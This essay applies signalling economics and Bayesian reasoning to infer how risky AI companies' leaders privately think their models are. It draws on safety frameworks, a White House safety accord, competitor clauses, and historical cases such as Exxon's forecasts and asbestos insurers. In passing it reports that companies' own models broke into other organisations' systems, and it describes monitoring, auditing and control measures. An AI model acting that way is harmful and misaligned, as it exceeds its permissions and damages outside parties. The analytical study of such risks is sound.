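Contracts would reveal more if Anthropic let customers pay extra for a higher liability limit. The fee would work like the price of a smaller deductible, and an outsider could compare the fees for chatbots with those for agents. Even then, the comparison would cover only harm to customers. If a model escaped and damaged a hospital that had no contract with Anthropic, these limits would not apply to the hospital's claim.

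### Refusing the Pentagon

Anthropic put a contract worth up to $200 million at risk by refusing to let the Pentagon use its models for all lawful purposes. The government responded by designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which also threatened its sales to defence contractors, who might have to stop using Claude in their work for the Pentagon.

Because the Pentagon had threatened this before Anthropic gave its final answer, the leaders knew they could lose more than the contract. If they expected to lose $100 million of profit on the contract and saw a 50% chance of losing another $2 billion elsewhere, the refusal had an expected cost of $1.1 billion. Anthropic may have recovered some of that by keeping employees who would otherwise have resigned and attracting customers who admired the decision.

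Anthropic objected to two uses for different reasons. Amodei said at the time that current AI was not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, which is a belief about how likely the models are to fail. He objected to mass domestic surveillance because he considered it incompatible with democratic values, a view someone could hold even if they were certain the software would work perfectly. Anthropic refused both uses together, so an outsider can't tell how much of the $1.1 billion it would have given up over reliability alone.

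The refusal is therefore poor evidence of how likely the leaders think a catastrophe is. It helps show how much they care about harm to other people, which is a different part of the identification problem. Leaders who will risk a billion dollars over how a customer uses their product probably give some weight to losses that the company would never bear. An outsider who assumes that they care only about profit would then set the loss in the inequality too low and overestimate the leaders' probability of catastrophe.

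### Betting $800 billion on staying in business

Mowshowitz counts roughly $800 billion in computing commitments by Anthropic. That is about 12 years of revenue at the rate of the third quarter of 2026, when the company took in $16.8 billion. Anthropic can meet these commitments only if it grows enormously or raises much more money, and its leaders presumably expect it to do one or the other.

The commitments might also show how likely the leaders think it is that an accident, a government ban or a long pause will stop the company from using the computing. Call that probability *r*. If the firm gains *G* when business continues and loses *K* when it stops, signing makes sense when

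(1 − *r*)·*G* ≥ *r·K*

which means that *r* is at most *G* / (*G* + *K*). Suppose the invented laboratory agrees to buy $100 billion of computing and expects to earn $150 billion from it. It gains $50 billion if all goes well. If it has to pay the full $100 billion whatever happens, its leaders must put *r* at 33% or less. If they can cancel after paying $10 billion, the limit rises to 83%, and the deal reveals very little.

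At least one of Anthropic's largest deals has an exit of this kind. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, from the newsletter capefearadvisors, reports that Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month under an agreement that runs to May 2029, but either side can cancel on 90 days' notice. From December 2026, the remaining 30 months would cost Anthropic $37.5 billion, while the notice period would cost about $3.75 billion. Anthropic has also arranged to lease Google chips from a company that borrowed about $35 billion to buy them. Broadcom guarantees $29 billion of that debt, so it might bear much of the loss if Anthropic could not pay. The guarantee is evidence of Broadcom's confidence in Anthropic as well as Anthropic's own.

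None of this rules out a strong fear of catastrophe. The 33% limit in the example is above the top of Amodei's public range of 10% to 25%. Leaders who think AI will soon be powerful enough to be very dangerous may also expect it to be very profitable, and so buy more computing. And if they expect human extinction within ten years, they have no financial reason to avoid payments due after that.

Anthropic's commitments to pay for chips whether or not it uses them may be more useful as evidence if it halts its work again. A long halt would lose more money for a company with such commitments than for one that could return its chips, so it would be stronger evidence of fear. An outsider would first have to check that Anthropic had not used the chips to serve more customers.

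## Separating belief from law, competition and publicity

A firm may hire an outside auditor because it fears an accident, has to obey a law, is copying a rival, or wants to reassure a customer or get good publicity. Several of these reasons can apply at once, so an outsider can estimate how likely the firm would have been to adopt the control if its leaders had not been worried, without identifying a single motive. Five questions help with this estimate.

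| Question | Where to look | What a "yes" implies |
|---|---|---|
| Did a law, a contract or an earlier promise require it? | Statutes, contracts, the safety framework | Only what goes beyond the requirement is evidence of worry |
| Did rivals adopt it at the same time? | Announcements a few days or weeks apart | A shared cause, such as a government request, may explain it |
| Did customers or investors ask for it? | Contract terms, prospectuses | The firm may have been buying sales or a better share price |
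| Did the firm announce it before it worked? | The two dates in the record | Until it works, it is only a promise |
| Would it have paid for itself anyway? | Savings, extra sales, the cost of the alternative | An unworried firm would probably have adopted it too |

Dates can settle some of these questions. Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023, two years before California passed SB 53, so the law can't explain why Anthropic wrote the policy, though it may help explain why the company still follows it. The order in which firms adopt a control also matters, because a late adopter may only want to avoid standing out, while the first has nobody to copy.

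The last question often takes some research to answer. In September 2026, Sam Altman said OpenAI would delay its stock market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that the company was also seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, at a valuation of roughly $1.4 trillion. If OpenAI could raise the money privately, this apparent sacrifice may have cost it little, and the goodwill alone could have made the delay worthwhile.

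### From 30% to 46%

The answers can be expressed as a number, the likelihood ratio. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 30% chance that a firm's leaders privately hold a high risk estimate, defined as at least a 5% chance of a $20 billion break-out in the next year. The firm then adopts a new control. The outsider judges that a firm with a high estimate had an 80% chance of adopting it, and any other firm a 40% chance.

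Of 100 firms like this one, 30 would have a high estimate, and 24 of those would adopt the control. Of the other 70, 28 would adopt it. That makes 52 adopters, 24 of which have a high estimate, so the outsider should now put the chance that this firm has a high estimate at 24/52, or about 46%.

The same calculation is quicker with odds. A 30% chance is odds of 3 to 7, and the likelihood ratio is 80% divided by 40%, or 2:

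odds afterwards = odds before × likelihood ratio

The odds become 6 to 7, which is 46% again. If the law requires the control and every firm obeys, all 100 firms adopt it, including the 30 with a high estimate. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so the outsider's probability stays at 30%.

Refusing a control is also evidence of a firm's risk estimate. If the firm had a free choice and turned the control down, it would be one of 48 refusers. Only six of those have a high estimate, so the chance that the firm has one would fall to 12.5%.

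A second control of equal strength doubles the odds again, to 12 to 7, or about 63%. This is correct only if, among firms with the same beliefs, those that adopt one control are no more likely to adopt the other. Suppose instead that the firm widened its monitoring and hired an investigator in response to a break-in, and that any firm that did one would also have done the other. The second control then adds no evidence, and the outsider's estimate should stay at 46%. Most real pairs of controls probably fall between these two cases.

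Rival explanations affect the result mainly by raising the 40%, the share of unworried firms that would adopt the control. If a large customer had insisted on the control, perhaps 90% of worried firms and 75% of unworried ones would have adopted it. The ratio would then be 1.2, so the outsider should raise the probability that the firm is worried from 30% to only 34%, even without proof that the firm acted for the customer's sake.

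The 80% and 40% are judgements, and the answer is sensitive to them. If only 20% of unworried firms would have adopted the control, the outsider's estimate should be 63% instead of 46%. If 60% would have, it should be 36%. It is wise to write these numbers down before learning what a particular firm did, because afterwards it is easy to persuade oneself that only a worried firm would have adopted the control.

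### Why expense is not enough

A costly signal is an action that is evidence of a firm's belief because it would be too costly for a firm that did not hold that belief. The idea comes from the economist Michael Spence, who shared a Nobel prize for it in 2001. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Markets with Asymmetric Information* (2001) describes his best-known model, in which employers can see how much education job applicants have but not how productive they are. Spence assumed that education does not improve productivity, and that less productive applicants need more effort, time or money to get it.

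Suppose a productive worker is worth $100,000 to an employer and an unproductive one $60,000. A year of study costs the productive worker $8,000 and the unproductive one $15,000. If employers pay $100,000 to anyone with three years of study and $60,000 to everyone else, productive workers will spend $24,000 to gain $40,000. Unproductive workers would have to spend $45,000 for the same gain, so they don't study. The employers' guess that educated applicants are productive is therefore right. Economists call this outcome a separating equilibrium.

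A study requirement separates the two groups only if it is between about 2.7 and five years. If employers required two years, everybody would study, because it would cost unproductive workers only $30,000, and if they required six, nobody would study.

Spence also found pooling equilibria, in which education does not distinguish between applicants. If employers expect education to be unrelated to productivity, they pay everyone the average wage, and no applicant has a reason to study.

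AI firms differ in how much they expect a control to save them. The invented laboratory described earlier could pay $200 million for a delay that removes a quarter of the risk of a $20 billion loss. Leaders who put that risk at 3% expect the delay to save $150 million, for a net cost of $50 million. Leaders who put it at 0.1% expect to save $5 million, for a net cost of $195 million. If looking careful is worth $100 million in goodwill, only the worried leaders delay. If it is worth $300 million, both groups delay, and if it is worth nothing, neither does.

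Even an expensive control can therefore fail to distinguish firms that believe the risk is high from firms that don't. Outsiders make this worse when they praise careful firms, because praise gives firms more reason to look careful. Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, lists this among the main difficulties in interpreting AI firms' behaviour: once a firm knows that others are judging it by a signal, the signal may no longer indicate the conduct it used to accompany. Rosenstock adds that firms don't choose which of their visible actions outsiders treat as signals, so a firm can mislead outsiders without trying to.

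CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, sorts costly signals in AI by when the sender pays.

| Kind | When the sender pays | An AI firm's version |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Only if it breaks a public promise | A safety framework |
| Sunk costs | At the start | A halted training run |
| Installment costs | Later, for as long as it keeps the commitment | Continuous monitoring of its models |
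| Reducible costs | At the start, though it may win the money back | Research on making models easier to interpret |

Promises are the hardest to rely on. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could reassure other countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. A promise distinguishes honest senders from dishonest ones only if breaking it would hurt a dishonest sender more than it would help, and the gains from powerful AI could be enormous. The sender's intentions may also change later, because new people take charge or the current leaders change their minds.

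A company's safety framework may mean little to later executives who didn't write it, and the consequences of breaking a promise may be too mild to stop the company from doing so, as when Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause in February 2026.

Document length is another signal that is losing value. In April 2026, Anthropic published a 244-page system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it was not releasing to the public, according to the University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap*. A few years ago, an unworried firm might not have bothered with anything comparable. *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (2026) models what happens when AI makes imitation easier. The weaker sender, which gains more from the help, uses AI to match the stronger sender's work, while the stronger sender may still work by hand. The two produce identical work with very different amounts of effort. An outsider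 can still learn from the experiments that a system card reports, since those are harder to fake than its prose, but should pay little attention to its length.

### Six signatures at the White House

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's new name for AI. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), the accord has four layers of protection: companies should monitor their models' abilities and alignment, have an internal team check that this monitoring works, hire an independent auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee all of it.

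Stan (2026) reports in *‘This is a start’* that Mark Zuckerberg came up with the idea for the accord after talking to the Speaker of the House at a state dinner, and sent round a draft before the signing. The accord set no penalties and no timetable. The companies set dates in December, when they agreed to form their safety teams, hire auditors and announce a plan for technical controls by the end of the month. They also promised to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027 and to aim for a first board committee review by the same date. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges are still voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

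A new auditor should not be taken as a sign that the company employing it is afraid. No law required the companies to sign, but the president backed the request. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, quotes a warning issued as the administration's AI task force began work in October: "A failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". All six companies took on the same commitments at the same time and announced them before anything was in operation.

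Signing could also have paid for itself. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, calls the accord a stopgap for federal legislation. Suppose a company expects the new measures to cost it $30 million a year, and thinks the accord lowers the annual chance of a law that would cost it $1 billion by five percentage points. That reduces its expected costs from legislation by $50 million a year, so it would expect to save money by signing even if its leaders think AI is perfectly safe.

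The signatories' public positions also suggest that the accord didn't sort them by belief. Dario Amodei, who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% to 25%, and Zuckerberg, who has treated deception by AI systems as a theoretical, longer-term risk, both signed it. Amodei called it only "a start". Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the developers were "moving together as one", which is close to the definition of pooling.

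All six boards may well have been alarmed, since the accord followed a series of break-ins by the companies' own models. But an outsider who thought there was a 30% chance that a given signatory held a high risk estimate should not change that figure because of the signing. The safety team, the auditor and the board committee also have the same cause, so counting them as three independent signs of worry would make the same mistake three times.

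A refusal to sign may reveal little about a company's beliefs, because companies also refuse for legal reasons or because they don't like an agreement that a competitor drafted. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the White House lunch, but neither company signed. If 1% of worried firms and 5% of unworried ones would refuse, a refusal would lower an outsider's estimate of the chance that a firm is worried from 30% to about 8%. If legal and competitive reasons led 20% of worried firms and 22% of unworried ones to refuse, the estimate would fall only to 28%. Both companies had some controls, since they had published their own safety frameworks in 2025.

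The accord had a precedent. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2024) records that 15 American AI companies made voluntary commitments to President Biden in 2023 and that Apple joined them in July 2024. Large AI companies seem to sign such documents under presidents with very different views of regulation.

Firms should differ in how they carry out the accord. One could hire an auditor on 31 December and show it a few documents, while another could let the auditor attack its monitoring software and give the board committee the power to stop a training run. An outsider should also discount anything a firm was doing before the accord. Anthropic had let a METR researcher test its monitoring from inside the company months earlier, so the accord can't explain that decision.

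### Do firms advertise danger?

Critics have long accused Anthropic of "doom marketing", which Bloomberg Law's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) describes as hyping products as so good that they're bad. A company that says its model can break into almost any computer is also advertising the model's intelligence, which many customers and investors will pay for. In June 2026, days after filing confidentially to sell shares, Anthropic suggested that the world might benefit from slower AI development, provided that other developers agreed and someone could enforce it.

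A related accusation is that firms talk about danger to get rules that suit them. A commentary from Fudan University notes that Amodei has highlighted Anthropic's support for AI laws in California, New York and Illinois, and argues that this presents the company's early compliance to investors as an advantage. If a law required every developer to spend $50 million a year on reports that Anthropic already produces, it would raise rivals' costs but barely change Anthropic's. The company would therefore gain from the law whether or not its leaders thought AI was dangerous.

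The best argument against publicity as the motive is that a reputation for danger can hurt a company. On 12 June, three days after Anthropic launched Mythos 5 and Fable 5, the US Department of Commerce banned foreign nationals from using them, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that the company suspended both models for all users the next day, and that the government lifted the restrictions less than three weeks after imposing them. The commentary *The Munition in Every Press Release* argues that Anthropic's safety branding may have given the government material for its legal case.

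Anthropic's leaders may not have foreseen the ban, so it does little to explain why they issued warnings before June. Their later warnings are better evidence. When Amodei called for a slowdown in September, he knew that the government could take his company's newest products off the market if it found them frightening enough. Several defence contractors had already begun moving to other AI suppliers, according to CFR's *Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*, although that dispute was about how the Pentagon could use Claude. But Amodei was also about to sell shares, and the buyers might have admired his caution.

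A firm that advertises danger to seem powerful should also disclose different things from a firm that is afraid. It should prefer to talk about what its models can do, and say as little as possible about its own carelessness. Anthropic's announcement that Mythos was too good at hacking for a general release fits the marketing explanation quite well. Its admission that contractors had used models without bioweapon filters for eleven months doesn't fit, because the lapse made the company look badly run. But a firm might also admit such a lapse because its lawyers worry about concealing it, or because it knows the news would leak.

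The accusation of publicity-seeking is strongest against statements and against controls that are cheap and easy to see. It is much weaker against controls that customers never hear about, or that cost more than any plausible publicity is worth. A firm can also believe its own warnings and still use them for publicity. If 80% of worried firms and 60% of unworried ones would issue dramatic warnings, an outsider who thought there was a 30% chance that a firm was worried should raise that to about 36% after hearing one. Some critics lower their estimate instead, which would be right only if unworried firms were more likely than worried ones to issue warnings.

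### Would they stop if they believed it?

Other sceptics look at what the firms do instead of how they talk. They argue that leaders who really thought AI might kill everyone would stop building it, and that since these leaders haven't stopped, they can't believe it.

This argument treats staying in business as refusing a control, and it has some force. At the value American agencies place on a life, cutting the risk of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point would be worth $3.4 trillion to the United States, more than twice the valuation OpenAI was seeking in September. Leaders who valued strangers' lives as highly as those agencies do, and who thought closing their company would cut the risk by even that much, should close it unless they expected its work to do enormous good.

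But when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, it argued that one firm's stopping might not make anyone safer if its rivals carried on. Leaders who believe this can put the chance of catastrophe at 20% and still carry on with a clear conscience. Rosenstock describes safe AI development as a collective action problem, in which even well-intentioned firms can't afford better practices alone.

The reply works only if it is almost completely true. If rivals would do most but not all of what the firm does, stopping could still reduce the risk slightly, and that reduction could be worth trillions of dollars. The leaders must therefore believe that stopping would achieve practically nothing or make things worse, or that the benefits of their work outweigh the danger. Leaders who cared only about money would give the same reply, so an outsider needs to check whether the firm's leaders behave as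 if they meant it.

Leaders who keep developing AI only because of their rivals should support enforceable limits on everyone, including themselves. Anthropic's conditional support for a slowdown fits this, but a company gives up nothing by supporting a global agreement if the agreement has almost no chance of happening. Its support for state transparency laws is no more convincing, because those laws would burden it so little. Lobbying for a rule that hurt the company more than its competitors, such as a mandatory wait for whichever developer is ahead, would be stronger evidence.

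They should also slow down when they can without falling behind, as Anthropic seems to have done in November. Competition is a less persuasive excuse for a firm in the lead. Its rivals may be working faster because of what it has released. If so, stopping would do more good than its leaders admit.

Finally, a firm's leaders should keep paying to prevent accidents that only their own models could cause. Rivals' plans are no reason to start a training run that has a 30% chance of ruining the company. When leaders go ahead with a run, an outsider can fairly conclude that they don't expect it to ruin the company. The sceptics' argument therefore works reasonably well for inferring a firm's estimate of its own accident risk, but badly for inferring its estimate of what AI in general will do to the world.

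### Safeguards that depend on a rival

Some firms include this reasoning about rivals in their safety frameworks. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) found that at least six of the 13 organisations with published frameworks referred, explicitly or implicitly, to the risk their models add to what competitors' models already pose. The six were Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

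OpenAI's clause on competitors, from April 2025, is among the most detailed. If another developer releases a model with dangerous abilities and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own, as long as this "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". OpenAI promises to announce any such change and to stay more protective than the other developer. Under Meta's framework, a model counts as critical only if the feared attack could not happen without it. Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its safeguards might depend on whether others adopted similar ones, but it removed the line in September.

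Under a policy like this, a firm can lower its safeguards because the world has become more dangerous. Suppose a firm's leaders think there is a 1% chance of an attack with an AI-designed pathogen, and that removing the filters from their own model would double it. A competitor then releases a similar model with no filters. The leaders now put the chance of an attack at 3%, and think that removing their own filters would raise it only to 3.1%. They might then remove the filters, and an outsider who saw only that change would conclude that the leaders had become less worried, even though their estimate of the risk had tripled.

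Williams and colleagues doubt that firms can apply such policies well. A firm would have to know how capable a competitor's model is, when it often isn't sure about its own, and judge safeguards that the competitor may keep secret. Total risk can also rise even if every firm follows its policy honestly. Two unprotected models may be more dangerous together than either is alone, and small increases that each seem acceptable can add up.

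Some harms also grow with the number of users. If a chatbot gives bad medical advice, its users are no safer because a competitor's chatbot is equally bad. A firm that relaxed its safeguards against bad advice because a competitor had done so could not claim that the harm would have happened anyway. An outsider could more reasonably take that decision as a sign that the firm's leaders thought the harm unlikely or didn't much mind it.

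Interpreting these policies requires a record of competitors' release dates as well as the firm's own controls. If a firm drops a safeguard the week after a competitor releases an unprotected model, its policy probably explains the change. If no comparable model has come out, it is more likely that the firm's leaders have lowered their estimate of the risk. If a firm keeps an expensive safeguard that its policy would let it drop, despite the disadvantage against a less careful competitor, fear of what its own model could do becomes a more plausible reason for the expense.

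## Testing the method where private beliefs became known

A company's private papers sometimes become public years later through archives, lawsuits or reporters. An outsider can then infer the company's risk estimates from its controls and compare them with what its employees wrote at the time. ExxonMobil is the best-documented case, because its scientists spent decades forecasting global warming.

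### What Exxon's scientists expected

In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023) reviewed 32 internal documents and 72 scientific papers from Exxon, which became ExxonMobil when it merged with Mobil in 1999. Seven of the internal documents and five of the papers contained a total of 16 global temperature forecasts. Company scientists produced 12 of these, usually with academic partners, and took the other four from outside research.

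The researchers counted a forecast as accurate if it differed from the temperatures that followed by no more than the statistical margin of error. Ten of the 16 forecasts, or 63%, met this test. Several forecasts were high and low versions of the same graph, and counting each graph or table once raises the figure to ten out of 12, or 83%. The forecast warming averaged 0.20°C per decade, give or take 0.04°C, which was about what government and academic scientists expected. The company's scientists also correctly predicted that human-caused warming would become detectable in about 2000.

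A 1982 briefing containing one of the forecasts circulated widely among Exxon's managers, marked for company use only. In 2000, the chief executive, Lee Raymond, nevertheless wrote that scientists did not understand the climate well enough to make "reasonable predictions".

Whether the managers believed the forecasts matters more for testing the method than whether the forecasts were accurate. Raymond may have sincerely distrusted his own scientists, and proof that a manager received a memo doesn't rule that out. Supran and Oreskes are not neutral about what Exxon knew, because they have given expert help to some of the people suing oil companies, but anyone can repeat their comparison of forecasts with temperatures.

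### Platforms for a higher sea

Outsiders in the 1990s could not read the oil companies' memos, but they might have noticed what the companies were building. The Los Angeles Times' *Big oil companies united to fight regulations* (2015), an investigation with Columbia University's journalism school, found that several companies had designed structures for a warmer climate. In the same decade, these companies belonged to or supported the Global Climate Coalition, a lobbying group that cast doubt on climate science.

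| Project | Precaution | Another reason for it | Who could see it at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shell's North Sea gas platform, 1989 | A deck one or two metres higher than planned | A run of severe storms | Anyone, because Shell announced it |
| Europipe, a gas pipeline to Germany, 1994 | Protection against more frequent storms | It helped to persuade German officials to approve the pipeline | European authorities |
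| Mobil's Sable gas field off Nova Scotia, 1996 | An allowance for half a metre of sea level rise in 25 years | Engineers on other large Canadian projects had begun to do the same | Canadian officials, who received an environmental assessment |
| Imperial Oil's Mackenzie Delta project, early 2000s | Warming included in the design calculations | Canada required companies to consider climate change | People at the public hearings |

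Without the memos, these choices would have indicated only the minimum probability a company assigned to the feared rise in sea level. Suppose that raising a $3 billion platform cost $10 million and that, if the sea rose that much, the extra height would cut the chance of a wave wrecking the platform over its lifetime from 2% to 1%. The extra height would then save an average of $30 million, which is 1% of $3 billion. A risk-neutral company should pay for it if it thought the chance of such a rise was at least one in three. If the extra height cost only $3 million, a 10% chance would be enough. A higher deck also helps in ordinary storms, which would lower the minimum further.

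The companies' defence fits within that range. An ExxonMobil spokesman told the newspaper that engineers normally plan for risks both "likely and unlikely". Mobil said in its 1997 advertisement that scientists could not predict warming "with certainty", and a company could believe that and still raise its platforms. The designs do show that these companies took rising seas seriously enough to pay for protection, which readers might not have guessed from their lobbying material.

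The higher decks aren't evidence of whether the companies thought governments should cut emissions. A platform's owner gets the whole benefit of a higher deck but only a tiny share of the benefit of a cooler planet, so a purely selfish company that was certain of global warming would raise its deck and fight limits on emissions. An AI firm could likewise spend heavily to protect itself from a danger while opposing rules that would protect everyone else.

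Some of the four projects are stronger evidence than others. Shell changed a platform it had been developing for years, when few other companies were doing anything similar. If 40% of seriously worried companies and 10% of others would have done that, an outsider who began with a 30% estimate that Shell was seriously worried should have raised that estimate to 63%. Mobil's engineers were following what was becoming normal practice. If 90% of seriously worried companies and 70% of others would have made the same allowance, an outsider with the same starting estimate for Mobil should have raised it only to about 36%.

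Shell's announcement also came before it joined the coalition. By 1995, the coalition was saying that most scientists questioned predictions of dangerous melting of the ice caps. An outsider who had kept a dated record of Shell's controls would have had good reason to doubt that its engineers agreed with the coalition.

All of these readings are right in direction, but the controls match the private evidence only loosely, because the forecasts were Exxon's while Shell and Mobil took the clearest precautions. Exxon did own part of Europipe, however, and its Canadian affiliate, Imperial, owned part of Sable. Another Los Angeles Times article from 2015 provides a closer match. It describes a team studying how a warming Arctic would affect the company's own operations while Exxon and its affiliates worked out how to play down the certainty of global warming in public. Reporters found the evidence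 in hundreds of documents, some of them in company collections at a Calgary museum and a university, so it helps establish what the company believed but would have been little use to an outsider at the time.

### The insurers who refused asbestos workers

Unlike Exxon's managers, who had detailed forecasts, the life insurers who turned away asbestos workers a century ago had almost no data. Hoffman (1918), in *Mortality from Respiratory Diseases in Dusty Trades (Inorganic Dusts)*, a report for the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, wrote that American and Canadian insurers "generally declined" these workers on the assumption that the work was unhealthy.

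Hoffman searched the records of Prudential, a large life insurer, and found only 13 deaths among asbestos workers between 1907 and 1914, three of them from tuberculosis of the lungs. Hoffman rightly considered this too few for definite conclusions, since the true share of deaths from tuberculosis could easily have been anywhere between 5% and 54%. A British factory inspector had also reported that five workers with wasting lung disease had died within five years at an asbestos factory with fewer than 40 staff.

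The insurers' assumption was correct. According to *Toward an Asbestos Ban in the United States*, the first official American compensation claim for an asbestos disease came in 1927, nine years after Hoffman's report. Anyone who had read that public report and concluded that insurers thought asbestos was dangerous would have been right about both the insurers' belief and the danger.

But the refusal was weaker evidence than it now appears. *Toward an Asbestos Ban* says that insurers refused the workers because of the high cost of their illnesses, which would imply that the insurers had seen many claims. But Hoffman, writing at the time, described an assumption. There were also few asbestos workers to insure, since American mines produced only 1,247 tons in 1914. If an insurer could have earned $5,000 a year from all of them but had to spend $10,000 a year to find the right premium, it would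 have refused them whether it thought the dust was deadly or merely unpleasant.

Insurers must have made assumptions about other trades too, and some were probably wrong. A refusal based on a wrong assumption would have looked the same as one based on a correct assumption. Like today's AI exclusions, the refusals also gave no evidence of what the manufacturers knew.

### Two-thirds of the firms with weak controls did not report them

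Outsiders also have to decide how to interpret a company's report that it has no problems. Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, passed in 2002 after a series of accounting scandals, requires American listed companies to state in their annual reports whether their controls over financial reporting work. In *How Effective Is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?*, Rice and Weber (2012) checked these statements for companies that later had to restate, or correct, their accounts. All of these companies had weak controls when they made the original errors.

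Only 32.4% of the companies had reported a weakness at the time, and the share was falling, according to Rice and Weber's 2011 summary of the study. The rest had told investors their controls were effective, and their auditors had agreed.

Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 30% chance that a company has a serious weakness. If about a third of weak companies report it and sound companies never report one, a clean report should lower that estimate only to about 22%. A clean report from an AI firm may be even less reassuring. Rice and Weber found that large companies and companies needing outside capital were less likely to report their weaknesses, and the leading AI developers are large companies that need a great deal of capital. The companies that did report were more likely to have a history of problems, or new managers or auditors.

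The study doesn't show how many of the silent companies were hiding something. Some managers may not have known that their controls were weak, just as Anthropic reportedly did not know that its contractors were using models without bioweapon filters. If so, the silence accurately reflected what they believed.

A follow-up study suggests why those who did know might have kept quiet. The American Accounting Association's *Now further reason for doubt about SOX 404* describes how Rice, Weber and Biyu Wu examined 659 companies that restated their accounts between late 2004 and 2010. Only 134 had warned investors about weak controls beforehand. Of the 525 that had not, 314 admitted weaknesses once they restated.

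The companies that had given a warning were later 5% to 10% more likely to face class actions from shareholders, and their top managers were 15% to 26% more likely to leave. The researchers think this is because a manager who has reported a weakness cannot easily claim later not to have known about it.

The leaders of an AI firm could draw the same lesson and avoid writing down any probability of disaster. Anthropic already warns investors that its statements about risk could be used against it in court. Without written estimates, outsiders will have nothing to check their inferences against, however many documents eventually become public.

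### Which cases come to light

People usually look for a company's private documents after something has gone wrong. Supran and colleagues chose ExxonMobil partly because it has the largest public collection of warming forecasts of any company, and dozens of American cities, counties and states are suing oil companies over what they knew. Rice and Weber studied only companies that had to correct their accounts, and caution that their results may not apply to companies whose weak controls never caused an error big enough to correct. The studies of directors' insurance and of edited annual reports avoided this problem by starting from companies' choices instead of known failures, but they checked those choices against later results rather than private beliefs.

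Concealment that ended in a lawsuit is over-represented among the known cases, which can make the method look far more reliable than it is. Suppose 1,000 companies adopt an expensive precaution, 300 because their leaders are seriously worried and 700 for other reasons, such as pressure from a regulator. The worried leaders are often right, so their companies end up in court more often, and private documents become public at 20% of them but at only 1% of the others. Historians would have documents from 60 worried companies and seven unworried ones. They would conclude that about 90% of the companies that adopted the precaution did so out of worry, when the true figure is 30%.

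Leaders' unfounded worries also rarely become public, because without an accident there is no lawsuit to reveal them. One exception involved GPT-2, an early language model. In February 2019, OpenAI withheld the full version because it feared people would use it to produce misleading text on a large scale. It released smaller versions first and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

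Outsiders who inferred from OpenAI's restriction on GPT-2 that the company's leaders were worried may well have been right, although some critics at the time called the restriction a publicity stunt. But they would have been wrong to infer that the model was dangerous. We know about this false alarm only because OpenAI announced the restriction. If a company quietly shelved a harmless model out of fear, outsiders would probably have no record of it.

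Even in the case of the Sable gas field, which seems to be one of the method's successes, Mobil's engineers expected too much sea-level rise. The Los Angeles Times points out that the sea off Nova Scotia is rising, as they expected, and faster than the global average. But they expected half a metre in 25 years, or 20 millimetres a year, and the global average has recently been 3 to 4 millimetres a year. Even at twice that rate, the sea would rise only about 20 centimetres in 25 years.

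The engineers may not have been wrong, because a design allowance is usually meant to cover a bad case rather than the most likely one. An outsider who took the half-metre as Mobil's forecast would have overestimated the sea-level rise the company expected. Similarly, an AI firm that builds its security to withstand a foreign intelligence agency may be planning for the worst attacker it can imagine, and may think such an attack quite unlikely.

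These cases are too few and too unrepresentative to show how often the method would give the right answer. In the oil and asbestos cases, it would have correctly suggested that the people taking precautions thought there was a danger, but it would not have shown how large they thought the danger was.

### What AI insiders have said

No AI developer's private risk estimates have become public the way Exxon's forecasts did. The closest substitutes are statements insiders made in public or under oath.

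Dario Amodei's 10% to 25% chance of catastrophe is the most specific estimate. It covers AI in general, so comparing it with Anthropic's controls means guessing how much of the danger Amodei attributes to Anthropic's models. Suppose the total is 10%, Anthropic's models account for 2 percentage points of it, and Anthropic's leaders expected the November delay to remove a tenth of those 2 points. That cut of 0.2 percentage points would be worth $1 billion to a company that could lose $500 billion in a catastrophe. Under these assumptions, a delay that cost $1 billion would match Amodei's estimate.

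However, the delay would make just as much sense if the leaders privately put the risk from their own models at 0.4% and expected the delay to halve it, so it can't show whether Amodei's public figure is sincere. Outsiders also hoped to use controls to check public statements, including this figure, so using the figure to check the controls would be circular.

#### The employees' letter

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI revealed that its models had broken into other companies' systems, AI company employees published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever became necessary. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signatories that day, including Amodei, and Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI,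 and Meta* (2026) reported the next day that the total had passed 1,200.

The signatories did not ask for an immediate slowdown, so people with very different risk estimates could sign. A copy of the list saved by akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, includes 70 comments from signatories, none of which gives a probability of disaster. One Anthropic employee did not think the current pace was dangerous yet, while another called the industry's goal of building things smarter than humans "an insane and suicidal thing to do" without a way to control them. A data scientist at Meta thought good outcomes were most likely but the risk of catastrophe was high enough to take seriously.

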